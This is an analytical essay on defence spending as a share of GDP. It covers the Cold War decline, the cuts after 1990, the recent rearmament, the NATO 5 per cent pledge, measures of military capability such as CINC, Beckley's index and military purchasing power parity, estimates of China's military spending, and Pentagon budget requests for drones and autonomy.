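The danger a country faces affects how much military capability its government buys, and that danger can change within months. If danger is the main influence on the share of GDP spent on defence, shares should have fallen after 1990, as the Cold War ended, and risen after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched its full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The rise should also be largest near Russia. Technology improves gradually, so cheaper capability should keep pushing shares down regardless of the danger. If economic growth is the main influence, shares should fall fastest where economies grow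 fastest.

Steadily rising weapon prices would push up defence spending as a share of GDP, but governments can respond by buying fewer weapons, so the timing of changes in that share is a poor test of the price explanation.

All these causes can operate at once. Turning points help distinguish them better than long trends do, because a gradual cause cannot easily explain a sudden reversal.

### The decline during the Cold War

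The years from 1960 to 1990 are the hardest to explain. US defence spending as a share of GDP fell by a third between 1962 and 1986. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Contemporary Trends in Militarisation* (2024) reports that the Soviet share probably fell about as much as the American one, although the two countries remained enemies.

This decline fits Fearon's version of the danger explanation, which holds that from the mid-1960s nuclear weapons made the major powers less afraid of invasion. The decline would refute a version that equated danger with the Cold War. The shorter swings also fit the danger explanation, since the US share fell after the withdrawal from Vietnam and rose again after 1979, the year the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

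Guided weapons came too late to explain much of the decline. They became standard only after 1991, and US defence spending as a share of GDP had already halved by 1979. Nuclear weapons came early enough, but they fit the danger explanation as well as the technological one.

Economic growth fits the American decline but not the regional pattern. Latin American economies grew quickly in the 1960s and 1970s, yet Fearon's graphs show a clear decline in military effort there only after the Cold War. This is evidence that growth alone is not enough to cause a decline, though countries with small armies also had less to cut.

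### The fall after 1990

The average country spent half as large a share of GDP on defence in 1990–2008 as in 1970–1990, according to Gupta's *Military Spending in IMF Fiscal Policy Advice*, a paper for the evaluation office of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The share fell in rich, middle-income and poor countries. In Europe, it fell from 2.5 per cent in the early 1990s to 1.5 per cent in 2014, according to the Center for Global Development's *From Peace Dividend to Defense Buildup*.

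The danger explanation fits this period best. The US share shrank by 1.7 per cent a year from 1962 to 1986 and by 5.4 per cent a year from 1986 to 1999. Neither economic growth nor progress in military technology sped up nearly that much. The fit is not perfect, because the faster decline began three years before the Berlin Wall fell. Something else must have started it, perhaps better relations with Moscow or worries about the deficit.

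The decline then slowed sharply. The Institute for Economics & Peace found that world defence spending as a share of GDP fell only slightly after 1995, while the number of service members per person kept falling. From 2008 until about 2020, the average country's share was roughly constant. Computers, sensors and guided weapons improved throughout those years, so if cheaper capability had been the main cause of the decline, shares should have kept falling. Technology may have reduced the number of soldiers without reducing the share of GDP spent on defence, as in Adams's model.

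The danger explanation does not fit these years well either. In the institute's Global Peace Index, conflict increased greatly after 2008, but the average level of militarisation, which combines spending with troop numbers and other measures, declined until 2022. This may be because most of the wars were civil wars, which gave distant governments little reason to arm.

### The American rise after 2001

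US defence spending as a share of GDP rose by 59 per cent between 1999 and 2010, with no comparable rise in Europe. The United States had the most advanced weapons in the world, so other causes outweighed any savings from them.

However, "danger" describes those causes only loosely. The attacks of September 2001 made Americans feel less safe, but no state was threatening to invade, and the US government chose to go to war in Iraq. Much of the extra money also paid for fighting rather than for building a stronger force. The period is good evidence that war raises the defence share, but weaker evidence for Fearon's model of deterrence.

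### Rearmament since 2014

NATO's European members and Canada responded to both Russian attacks, but far more strongly to the second. Figures in CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026) show that their real defence spending grew by 33 per cent between 2014 and 2022, or 3.6 per cent a year, and by 54 per cent between 2022 and 2025, or about 15 per cent a year.

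The rise is also largest near Russia. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, gives NATO's estimates for 2026 as 5.3 per cent of GDP for Lithuania, 5.1 for Estonia, 4.9 for Latvia and 4.7 for Poland, all of which border Russia. The estimates for most members are between 2 and 3 per cent. Greece, at 3.7 per cent, is an exception, but it has a long-standing dispute with neighbouring Türkiye.

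According to IMF research quoted by Fakti.bg, half of the world's countries raised their defence spending between 2020 and 2024. Nearly 40 per cent of countries spent more than 2 per cent of GDP on defence in 2024, up from 27 per cent in 2018.

### Seven contrasting countries

The table compares seven countries. The shares and spending come from SIPRI, and the last column compounds yearly growth rates from the IMF (2026).

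| Country | Share of GDP, 2016 | Share of GDP, 2025 | Real military spending, 2016–25 | Output per person, 2017–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 3.7% | 40% | +1,501% | not listed |
| Russia | 5.4% | 7.5% | +96% | +20% |
| Poland | 1.9% | 4.5% | +207% | not listed |
| Germany | 1.1% | 2.3% | +118% | +0.5% |
| Japan | 0.9% | 1.4% | +61% | +6% |
| India | 2.5% | 2.3% | +39% | +41% |
| Saudi Arabia | 9.2% | 6.5% | +12% | +12% |

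At first sight, these figures support the growth explanation, since the share fell in fast-growing India and doubled in stagnant Germany. A larger comparison also seems to support it. The IMF lists output per person for 14 of the 40 countries with the largest military budgets. Of these 14, the defence share rose in all eight of the slowest-growing countries, but in only one of the six fastest-growing, Russia.

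But slow growth can only keep a share from falling, and Germany's share doubled because its real spending more than doubled. Six of the eight slow-growing countries are also NATO members that rearmed after 2022, so the pattern may reflect their alliance more than their economies. Fast-growing countries near Russia rearmed too. SIPRI's figures imply that Poland's economy grew by about 30 per cent between 2016 and 2025 and Romania's by about 45 per cent, yet Poland's share more than doubled and Romania's rose from 1.4 to 2.3 per cent.

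Other research also suggests that growth alone does not lower the share. *A dynamic panel analysis using SIPRI’s extended military expenditure data* estimates that middle powers' military spending has an income elasticity above one, so it grows faster than income.

India shows how economic growth can hide a response to danger. In May 2025 it fought a short conflict with Pakistan, and its military spending that year rose by 8.9 per cent in real terms. The government spent 50 per cent more than planned on military aircraft. But the economy grew by 7.6 per cent, so military spending hardly changed as a share of GDP. Without that growth, the same increase would have raised a share of 2.3 per cent to 2.5 per cent. Politics also mattered. The Wire reports that Indian governments have resisted calls to spend 3 per cent of GDP on defence.

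In Japan, danger is the more obvious cause. The government began a military build-up in 2022 because of concerns about China and North Korea, and defence spending as a share of GDP is now the highest since 1958. Ukraine and Russia are at war, which raises spending directly, though only Ukraine is fighting off an invasion. Ukraine's military spending, at 40 per cent of GDP, is more than its own economy could support. Its partners gave $52.2 billion to its state budget in 2025, equal to 62 per cent of its military spending.

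### NATO's spending pledge

In June 2025 NATO's members agreed to spend 5 per cent of GDP a year on defence and security by 2035. NATO's *The Hague Summit Declaration* (2025) divides this into at least 3.5 per cent for core defence and up to 1.5 per cent for related spending. Each member must submit annual plans, and the alliance will review the targets in 2029. The previous target, agreed in 2014 after Russia annexed Crimea, was 2 per cent.

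As well as soldiers and weapons, core defence as defined in NATO (2026) includes pensions for retired military staff, peacekeeping, stockpiles, and research, even on projects that fail. It excludes civil defence, and includes police and coastguards only to the extent that they have military training and equipment and could realistically deploy abroad under military command.

The other 1.5 per cent can go to innovation, the arms industry, protecting infrastructure and computer networks, and preparing civilians for emergencies. The declaration also lets members count direct contributions to Ukraine's defence and its arms industry.

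SIPRI warns that NATO has given little guidance on what counts in the second category, and that this encourages "creative accounting". Italy reportedly tried to include a bridge to Sicily. According to NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026), 17 members are already expected to meet the 1.5 per cent guideline in 2026, but only five are expected to meet the 3.5 per cent one. Some of the 17 have probably relabelled money they would have spent anyway.

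The shares in the table avoid most of this problem because SIPRI uses its own definition of military spending. But the pledge will make future shares harder to interpret, because a government may hold core spending at 3.5 per cent of GDP only to keep its promise. It would then have to spend more whenever its economy grew, even if the danger receded or weapons became cheaper.

### Protection by allies

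A state with a strong ally can spend less on defence than the threats it faces would otherwise require, which economists call free-riding. Europe's low share in 2014 may therefore reflect confidence in American protection as well as safety from Russia. The share can also rise without any change in the enemy if the ally becomes less reliable. SIPRI attributes Europe's rearmament both to the war in Ukraine and to uncertainty about American security guarantees.

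Defence spending by NATO's European members and Canada had already accelerated before President Trump returned to office. NATO puts their real increase in 2025 at nearly 20 per cent, so the 54 per cent rise over 2022–25 implies growth of about 13 per cent a year between 2022 and 2024. The invasion is the more likely cause of that earlier acceleration, although some governments may have anticipated Trump's return.

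American pressure better explains some of the later increases. Spain is far from Russia, but it raised military spending by 50 per cent in 2025, to 2.1 per cent of GDP, above NATO's old target. It has refused to go higher. Taiwan promised to spend 5 per cent of GDP by 2030 after Trump called for 10 per cent, though tension with China was rising at the same time.

### Competition from other spending

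Pensions, health care and interest on debt also compete with defence for money. According to the Institute for Economics & Peace, military spending worldwide fell from over 10 per cent of government budgets in 2000 to less than 7.5 per cent in 2022, which suggests that governments gave defence a lower priority. But military spending as a share of GDP changed much less. Much of the fall in the budget share therefore came from growth in other programmes, which did not have to take money from defence. Gupta also cites studies of rich countries in which military and social spending tended to rise together.

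Governments can usually find the money when they want to rearm. *Wars Impose Lasting Economic Costs, While More Defense Spending Means Hard Choices* (Balima, Lagerborg and Weaver, 2026) summarises IMF research on large build-ups in 164 countries since the Second World War. A typical build-up lasted nearly three years and added 2.7 percentage points of GDP to defence spending, while government deficits grew by 2.6 points. In slides on the research, the IMF (2026) adds that moving money from other budgets played a major role in only a quarter of build-ups.

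Borrowing has limits, though, since public debt rose by about 7 per cent of GDP within three years. Gulf Times' *Nato defence push already strains Europe's budgets* (2026) describes a split within NATO between countries with room to borrow, such as Germany, and countries with strained budgets, such as Britain, France and Italy. Germany has exempted military spending above 1 per cent of GDP from its deficit limit, and its military spending grew by 24 per cent in 2025. Britain's fell by 2 per cent, and it is cutting foreign aid to pay for later increases. Both face the same Russian threat, so budget pressure probably explains part of the difference in how quickly they rearm.

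### Oil prices and hidden spending

Saudi Arabia's share fell by nearly a third even though its real military spending rose. SIPRI's figures imply that Saudi GDP, adjusted for consumer prices, grew by about 59 per cent between 2016 and 2025, but according to the IMF, output per person grew by only 12 per cent from 2017. Population growth explains some of the gap, and higher oil prices probably explain much of it, because they raise the value of Saudi output without raising its volume. If military spending had stayed the same, GDP growth alone would have cut the share to 5.8 per cent. The fall to 6.5 per cent is therefore no evidence that Saudi Arabia felt safer or found cheaper ways to defend itself.

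Secrecy makes the figures for Russia and Iran uncertain. Russia classified about 79 per cent of its national defence budget in 2025, up from 73 per cent the year before, so its 7.5 per cent share is an estimate. Iran's share fell from 2.8 to 2.1 per cent between 2016 and 2025, but it pays for parts of its drone and missile programmes outside the official military budget, often with oil revenue, so its true share may have fallen less than this, or not at all.

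### What would separate the explanations further

Changes in danger best explain why defence spending fell as a share of GDP after 1990 and why countries have rearmed since 2022. Alliances and budgets affected how much and how quickly each country changed its spending. Cheaper capability explains neither turning point, although it may have added to the long decline. Economic growth, nuclear deterrence and cheaper capability all remain possible causes of the decline before 1990.

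Intelligence assessments from the 1960s and 1970s could help test the explanations for the earlier period. If governments' estimates of the risk of invasion fell before their defence spending did as a share of GDP, that would support Fearon's explanation. If the share fell while the estimates stayed high, growth or technology would be the more likely cause. To distinguish growth from technology, researchers would need to know how much the same military task, such as stopping an armoured division, cost in different decades.

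For now, the best test would be the end of the war in Ukraine. If Russia then became less threatening, the danger explanation predicts that shares would fall. NATO members might keep their shares high because of the pledge, so countries outside the alliance would provide clearer evidence.

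## Whether military capability has risen, and how it is measured

Analysts disagree about whether armed forces grew stronger while defence shares fell, partly because they measure different things.

### Absolute and relative capability

Absolute capability is what a force could do to a fixed target, such as a bridge or an armoured division equipped as it was in 1975. Relative capability is how the force would fare against its current rival. The US Air Force needs far fewer aircraft to destroy a bridge than it did in 1944, so its absolute capability for that task has risen. But its relative capability may have fallen for a task such as getting those aircraft to a bridge in eastern China.

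All states can gain absolute capability at the same time, but they cannot all gain on one another. Subtracting a rival's growth identity from a state's own gives:

growth in capability bought, relative to the rival ≈ difference in growth of real spending + difference in growth of capability per dollar

If both sides can buy the same technology at the same price, the last term is zero and only their budgets affect the balance, even if capability has become much cheaper.

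Modern War Institute's *How Do You Actually Measure Military Capability* counts submarines and weights them by quality. By this measure, the American and Soviet fleets both grew towards the end of the Cold War, but the US share of the world total stayed between 30 and 40 per cent.

Even when two rivals gain equally, a war between them would be more destructive, and both pull ahead of states that did not modernise. The gains may also favour one task over another. If two states on either side of a strait both acquire anti-ship missiles, each finds it harder to invade the other. Relative capability therefore depends on the task and the place, which is a problem for any index that gives a country a single score.

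### The Composite Index of National Capability

Political scientists most often use the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) to measure capability. It comes from the Correlates of War Project, an academic project that collects data on wars. The current version, *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, covers 1816 to 2022. The index has six components: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. A country's score is the average of its shares of the world total for each component.

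A country might have 4 per cent of the world's people, 5 per cent of its city dwellers, 5 per cent of its steel production, 16 per cent of its energy consumption, 5 per cent of its soldiers and 35 per cent of its military spending. These figures are invented but roughly match those of the United States. The six shares add up to 70, so the country's score is 70 ÷ 6, or about 11.7 per cent.

All countries' CINC scores add up to 100 per cent, so the index measures relative capability. If every country doubled its steel output, army and budget, no score would change. The index therefore cannot show whether capability has risen in absolute terms.

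CINC also measures relative capability poorly when armies replace people with equipment. If a state cuts its army from 10 to 5 per cent of the world's soldiers, its CINC score falls by about 0.8 of a percentage point, even if better weapons make the smaller army stronger. Military spending is also one of CINC's components, so using CINC to test whether spending tracks capability partly compares spending with itself.

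The political scientist Michael Beckley pointed out in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that, by CINC, China has been the world's most powerful state since 1996. That is hard to believe, because CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* dates the start of serious Chinese modernisation to the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, which exposed how little China could do to deter foreign intervention.

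The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017) concedes that such comparisons treat equal quantities as equal contributions to capability, which is sometimes questionable. A conscript, for example, counts as much as a professional soldier. The project set out to capture what scholars regarded as the main components of national capability rather than to build the best predictor of success in war. An error in a single component can also distort a country's score. A typing mistake in the number of Russian soldiers in 2000 raised Russia's score from 0.05 to 0.11 until the project corrected it.

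### GDP multiplied by GDP per head

Beckley's alternative starts from the observation that large, poor countries use up most of their output feeding, policing and governing their own people. What matters in a contest is what they have left. Nobody records that directly, so Beckley approximates it by multiplying GDP by GDP per head:

GDP × (GDP ÷ population) = GDP² ÷ population

Beckley measures power by multiplying GDP by GDP per head. GDP measures the size of the economy, and GDP per head is a proxy for how efficiently the country uses its resources. In the First Opium War, China had a larger economy than Britain but a much lower income per head, and it lost. Beckley found that this measure predicted the outcomes of great-power wars and disputes over the past 200 years better than gross measures such as GDP or the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC).

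SIPRI's figures for 2025 imply a GDP of about $31 trillion for the United States and $20 trillion for China. China's economy is almost two-thirds as large, but its population is about 1.4 billion to America's 340 million, so its score on Beckley's measure is only about a tenth of the American one. The score is very sensitive to the exchange rate because GDP enters the formula twice. If adjusting for China's lower prices raises its GDP by a factor of 1.6, its score rises by a factor of 2.6, to about a quarter of the American score.

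The measure includes no military data, so two countries with the same population and income get the same score even if one spends 1 per cent of GDP on defence and the other 5 per cent. It may be a good guide to who would win a long war in which both sides mobilised their economies, but it cannot show how falling defence shares have affected states' current forces.

### Counting accumulated equipment

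Estimates of accumulated equipment come closer to measuring a force. One method adds up past purchases and subtracts wear:

stock this year = stock last year × (1 − depreciation rate) + new purchases

At a depreciation rate of 10 per cent a year, a weapon bought ten years ago still counts for 35 per cent of its price. This method smooths out sudden changes in budgets, but it values weapons by their cost, so it cannot show whether a more expensive weapon is worth the money.

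The other method counts weapons. Collin Meisel, Jonathan Moyer and Sarah Guberlet used yearly inventories for more than 180 countries between 1970 and 2015 to build the Military Equipment Index, the source of the submarine figures. They sorted each type of weapon into generations by its offensive power, protection, mobility and electronic links. They multiplied the number of weapons in each generation by a weight assigned to that generation, then expressed each country's total as a share of the world's.

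| Country | Share of weighted equipment, 2015 | Share of world military spending, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 30.5% | 36% |
| Russia | 9.1% | 4% |
| China | 8.7% | 13% |
| Saudi Arabia | 1% | 5.2% |

The table compares a stock of equipment with one year's spending, so it does not show that Russia got more than twice as much for its money as the average country. Russia still had equipment that the Soviet Union had paid for, whereas China had been rearming quickly for a much shorter time. The index also counts a stored tank the same as one in service, on the argument that most stored tanks can return to use within a year.

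Many countries replaced large numbers of simple tanks with fewer, more capable ones. Suppose an army replaces 1,000 old tanks with 400 new ones. If each new tank counts as three old ones, the army's measured tank strength rises by 20 per cent, but if each counts as two, it falls by 20 per cent. Meisel and colleagues set these weights by judgement, though they compared the results with other scoring systems and with a depreciated ten-year sum of military spending. The index therefore can't be used to determine whether better weapons have made up for smaller numbers, because its weights already assume how much better the new weapons are.

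### Military purchasing power parity

Budgets measure what goes into a force, and comparing them across countries requires an exchange rate. At market rates, a dollar pays for far more military labour in China than in the United States. Peter Robertson therefore constructed a military purchasing power parity, an exchange rate based on local pay and equipment prices, to compare what defence budgets buy in different countries.

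Robertson (2021), in *Debating defence budgets*, describes the method. It divides each budget into personnel, operations and equipment, and estimates how much each costs relative to the United States. For personnel it uses relative wages, adjusted for skill. For operations, such as maintenance and supplies, it uses the general purchasing power parity that economists apply to GDP, and for equipment it uses relative equipment prices. The military rate is the average of the three, weighted by their shares of the budget:

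military rate = personnel share × wage rate + operations share × general rate + equipment share × equipment rate

In 2017 the market exchange rate for China was 6.8 yuan to the dollar and the general purchasing power rate was 4.2. *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham, 2024) reports that Robertson put the rate for military labour at only 1.2. If each of these three rates applies to a third of the budget, with the market rate used for equipment, the average is 4.1 yuan to the dollar. A yuan then buys about 1.7 times as much defence as the market rate suggests, which is close to the 1.62 that Robertson reports for 2019.

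The adjustment is larger for poorer countries with many soldiers. It more than triples the budgets of India, Russia and Türkiye. At market rates, China, India and Russia together spent $378 billion in 2019, about half the $734 billion the United States spent. At military purchasing power parity, they spent $840 billion, more than the United States. The common claim that the United States outspends the next several countries combined therefore depends heavily on which exchange rate is used.

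Rich allies gain less from the adjustment. In *European countries catching up to US on military spend* (University of Western Australia, 2026), Robertson estimates that NATO's European members, excluding Türkiye, spent 73 per cent as much as the United States in 2025, compared with 58 per cent before the adjustment. Including Canada and Türkiye raises the figure to 85 per cent. But the total probably overstates what the allies could do together, because each country pays for its own headquarters, training and support.

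None of this changes a country's defence share, since both its spending and its GDP are in its own currency. It also doesn't measure what a force can do. Robertson gives the example of the Afghan National Army, which collapsed in 2021 despite years of heavy spending. The equipment rate is another weak point. Outside the Beltway's *Real Military Spending* quotes The Economist explaining that, when it used Robertson's method, it left equipment at market prices because much of it is imported and its quality is hard to judge.

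### The dispute over China's spending

Military purchasing power parity matters most for China, which is secretive about its budget and whose costs differ greatly from American ones. Robertson (2023), in *The Military Rise of China*, objects that estimates of Chinese military spending range implausibly from a quarter of US spending to nearly the same amount.

The lowest estimates start from China's official budget and add some items it omits, such as part of military research. CSIS lists estimates of this kind from SIPRI and the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS). *DOD estimates actual Chinese military spending between $330B and $450B* (Bertuca, 2024) reports a wider range from the Pentagon. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), an American research laboratory, built its own index of military costs because it doubted that market rates apply to state-owned arms makers. AEI produced the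 highest estimate in the table by adjusting for buying power and adding military items outside the budget, according to Newsweek's *'True Size' of China's Military Budget Could Match US Spending*.

| Source | Year | China's spending | Relative to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | 2025 | $246.5 billion | 26% |
| SIPRI | 2025 | $335.5 billion | 35% |
| IISS | 2025 | $341 billion | 36% |
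| Pentagon | 2024 | $330–450 billion | not given |
| Fravel and colleagues | 2024 | $471 billion | 36–38% |
| Johns Hopkins APL | 2020 | about $500 billion | 66% |
| Robertson | 2025 | about $600 billion | 64% |
| AEI | 2022 | $711 billion | near parity |

The percentages in the first three rows divide by SIPRI's US figure of $954 billion.

Fravel and colleagues argue that the high estimates contain two mistakes. One is that they add off-budget items for China but not for the United States. If the Chinese total includes the coastguard and support for veterans, the American total should too, which raises it from about $850 billion to more than $1.2 trillion.

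The other concerns exchange rates. An American sergeant earns about $2,730 a month and a Chinese one of equivalent rank about 7,300 yuan, which implies 2.7 yuan to the dollar, not 1.2. High estimates also often convert weapons at the general rate of 4.2, but the World Bank's rate for machinery and equipment is 9.3. Equipment therefore costs China more than the market rate suggests, partly because China imports advanced components and machine tools. Using 2.7 and 9.3 in the worked example cuts the adjustment from 1.7 to 1.3. Fravel and colleagues convert each category separately, make some further refinements and arrive at 1.4.

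They also doubt that the comparison is like for like. A Chinese conscript serves for two years, while many American soldiers serve much longer and train more realistically. Higher American pay may be buying better soldiers.

The wage evidence is persuasive, but the equipment rate is less so because it covers civilian machinery, much of it imported, whereas China builds warships in its own yards with local labour and steel. Fravel and colleagues also argue that China has fewer modern aircraft, nuclear submarines and carriers than a budget of $700 billion would produce. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because countries build up their ships and aircraft over decades and China spent far less 20 years ago.

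Much of the disagreement about the ratio of Chinese to American spending comes from how American spending is counted. Robertson's estimate of Chinese spending, $600 billion, is only about a quarter higher than Fravel and colleagues' $471 billion, and it is for a later year. But Robertson's ratio is 64 per cent and theirs is 36 to 38 per cent, because they include $369 billion of spending on veterans in the American total. Most of that money adds nothing to what US forces can do today. Leaving out veterans' benefits and family support for both countries would raise their ratio to about 46 per cent.

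The growth of Chinese spending is less controversial than its level. According to CSIS, spending rose from $86 billion in 2006 to $335 billion in 2025, after adjusting for inflation. Robertson found that spending on equipment had grown by 10 per cent a year in real terms since 2010, fast enough to double about every seven years.

In December 2026 a Washington consultancy concluded that China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. Officially, equipment made up 42.4 per cent of China's 2024 defence budget, or about $98 billion at market exchange rates. This is well below American spending on procurement, so the conclusion can hold only if China buys a lot of equipment off-budget, if its equipment spending is converted at a rate that values it more highly than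 the market rate does, or both.

### War outcomes as a check

Wars test capability directly, and their outcomes often contradict the indices. Russia failed to take Kyiv in 2022, although its military budget in 2021 was about ten times Ukraine's at market exchange rates and it had more people, steel and tanks.

Stephen Biddle, a defence scholar at Columbia University, argued in *Military Power* (2004) that such failures are normal. Standard measures of national strength had predicted the winners of twentieth-century wars little better than a coin toss. Biddle attributed success mainly to force employment, the way an army uses its troops and weapons. By 1918, European armies had worked out how to survive modern firepower. Soldiers dispersed, used cover, moved in small groups while others fired to keep the enemy under cover, and coordinated infantry with artillery and later tanks. Defenders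 deployed in depth and kept reserves. Biddle calls these methods the modern system. They are difficult to learn, and many armies never master them.

The theory explains why better weapons produce such uneven results. Technology has made mistakes much deadlier, but skilled opponents are still hard to destroy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a barrage kills 10 of every 1,000 soldiers standing in the open and one of every 1,000 who are dispersed and under cover. If firepower becomes 20 times as lethal, it kills 200 of every 1,000 in the open but only 20 of every 1,000 under cover.

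The Gulf War of 1991 is Biddle's main modern case. The American-led coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000, and many observers credited its technology. But the Iraqis had dug their positions badly and often failed to post guards who could give warning. In Biddle's computer simulations of one tank battle, American losses rose sharply when the Iraqis made fewer of these mistakes. In Afghanistan in 2002, American forces watched a small valley intensively before attacking it, but found fewer than half of the al-Qaeda positions before their troops met them on the ground.

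Critics accept that skill matters but dispute how independent it is of other factors such as wealth. Beckley argued in *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* (2010) that rich countries consistently fight better than poor ones, so wealth may explain skill as well as equipment. This would support using GDP per head to measure military efficiency. It fits less well with cases such as North Vietnam, a poor country with a very capable army.

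Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy, asked in a 2005 exchange whether Biddle had a theory of war or only of battle. A state can win most of its battles and still lose the war, as the United States did in Vietnam. In *Winning with Allies* (2005), Richard Andres, Craig Wills and Thomas Griffith interpreted Afghanistan differently, arguing that accurate air power forces defenders to scatter and hide, after which even poorly trained local allies can defeat them. On this view, guided weapons reduce the skill the attacker needs on the ground.

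Skill also costs money, because training uses fuel, ammunition and instructors. An army that cuts exercises to buy equipment will look stronger in an inventory than it is.

### The balance between the United States and China

Congress set up the Commission on the National Defense Strategy, a bipartisan panel, to review American defence plans. In 2024 the panel concluded that China had "largely negated the U.S. military advantage in the Western Pacific" through two decades of investment. Pringle quotes that judgement and the panel's warning that the balance would keep shifting towards China unless US policy changed significantly.

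The judgement concerns one region. American forces have commitments around the world and would have to cross an ocean to fight near Taiwan, while China would fight close to its own bases. China can therefore catch up there while spending much less overall, even as US weapons improve.

The Pentagon's annual report on China, published in December 2025, called the country's military build-up "historic" and described the American homeland as increasingly vulnerable (Noury, *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*, 2025). Part of the reason is the DF-27, a missile with a range of up to 8,000 kilometres that can carry a conventional warhead to Hawaii, Alaska and the north-western United States. One version can attack ships. Andrew Erickson, a professor at the US Naval War College, notes that China is the first country publicly known to have fielded a conventional missile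 of intercontinental range (The Tribune, *Chinese military threat grows, according to Pentagon report*, 2026).

Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, stresses that China has kept advancing towards its 2027 military goals despite extensive purges of its commanders. American intelligence testimony in April 2026, reported by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN (2026), was more mixed. China's stock of DF-26 missiles, which can hit bases and aircraft carriers, grew by 50 in 2025 to 550, while its stock of ground-launched cruise missiles fell from 400 to 300. According to the testimony, Chinese leaders were not yet confident that their forces were ready for a large operation against Taiwan, especially if the United States and its allies intervened.

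A US intelligence report a month earlier had found that China had no plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and knew that a landing would be very difficult and might fail. The South Korean newspaper Asia Today (2026) cites Bloomberg's view that the report's milder tone also matched President Trump's softer policy towards China, so the change from earlier warnings may be partly political.

These assessments are compatible. Missiles can threaten American ships and bases, which makes intervention more dangerous for the United States, but they do not enable China to land an army across 130 kilometres of sea and keep it supplied. That remains the harder task for China, and it depends on the coordination between services that Biddle's theory treats as decisive.

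China has not fought a major war since 1979, and its own military writers use the term "peace disease" for the complacency that long peace can bring. In *Peace Disease*, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) looked for evidence of China's military readiness in its exercises and operations. They also interviewed military personnel from the United States, Japan, India, Taiwan and elsewhere who had dealt with Chinese forces at sea, in the air and on land. One chapter covers Chinese weaknesses that an opponent could exploit.

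## How much of military AI is paid for outside defence budgets

Armed forces can use technology that firms develop for civilian markets, known as dual-use technology, and defence budgets do not show its full cost. Much of AI is dual-use, because civilian firms and their investors pay for most of the chips, data centres and models. A state's defence spending as a share of GDP can therefore understate what its forces could do with AI.

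Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company spends $5 billion developing an AI model and that the armed forces account for 1 per cent of its sales. If the company recovers its costs through its prices, the armed forces contribute about $50 million towards development. If they had developed the same model themselves, the defence budget would have covered the whole $5 billion. In the growth identity, buying from the company appears as higher capability per dollar.

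### The military's shrinking share of research

In 1960 the US military was the world's most important sponsor of research. The table shows how far its share of research funding has fallen since, using figures from the Congressional Research Service's *The Global Research and Development Landscape and Implications for the Department of Defense*. The last row is calculated from the first two.

| Share | 1960 | 2019 |
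|---|---|---|
| US research as a share of world research | 69% | 30% |
| US military research as a share of world research | 36% | 3.1% |
| US military research as a share of US research | 52% | 10% |

The military's share of world research fell by a factor of almost 12. A factor of 2.3 came from research growing faster abroad than in the United States, and the remaining factor of five came from civilian research outgrowing military research within the United States. American businesses paid for a third of the country's research in 1960 and 71 per cent in 2019.

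As with the defence share of GDP, a smaller share does not mean less money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of its spending bill, lists $203 billion for research, development and testing, but most of that would go to developing and testing particular weapons. The administration requested $25.7 billion for science and technology, the part of the research budget closest to general research.

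The Pentagon now counts on civilian research when it plans its own. The *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, lists $1.5 billion of savings from science and technology. Some of the savings come from cutting research that has no specific defence purpose and that private firms are likely to fund anyway.

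### What the Pentagon has requested for autonomy

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2026 was the first to give autonomy its own section. DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech* reports a total of $13.4 billion, or about 1.3 per cent of that year's defence budget. The total includes $9.4 billion for aerial vehicles, $2.4 billion for vessels on and under the water, and $210 million for ground vehicles. Only $1.2 billion was for the autonomy software and other technology that lets these machines work together.

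The 2027 request was much larger, at $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office that develops and tests drones and had received $225.9 million in 2026. DAWG had absorbed Replicator, a Biden-era programme to field thousands of cheap drones. Only $1 billion was in the regular budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The other $53.6 billion depended on a reconciliation bill. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said the department used reconciliation partly for fast-changing technology because it allows more time to commit the money.

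The proposed 242-fold increase in DAWG's budget exaggerates the change. A Pentagon official quoted in Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight* said the request brought together drone efforts from across the department for the first time. It covered buying, operating and maintaining drones, and training people to use them. The group would also have had up to five years to spend the money, or about $11 billion a year if spread evenly over that period.

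A better comparison includes all drones and the defences against them. For 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone systems, or $16.5 billion in total. For 2027 it requested $54.0 billion and $20.6 billion, which add up to the roughly $75 billion reported in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). By this count, the 2027 request is still about four and a half times the 2026 request.

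### How much Congress has approved

Congress has not yet approved any of this money, and the bills in progress contain only a small part of what the Pentagon wanted for DAWG:

- The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* lists $1 billion.
- The Senate committee's bill adds $3 billion. If this comes on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, DAWG would get $4 billion, or 7 per cent of the full request.

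The rest has little chance of passing because it depends on the stalled reconciliation request. In November Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen". He added that any smaller bill would have to cover the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget, as Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reports.

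In October the Pentagon announced that a new task force within Special Operations Command would absorb DAWG, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*. The Pentagon hopes to turn the task force into a full command, which also needs approval from Congress.

### Scharre's 1 per cent and other counts

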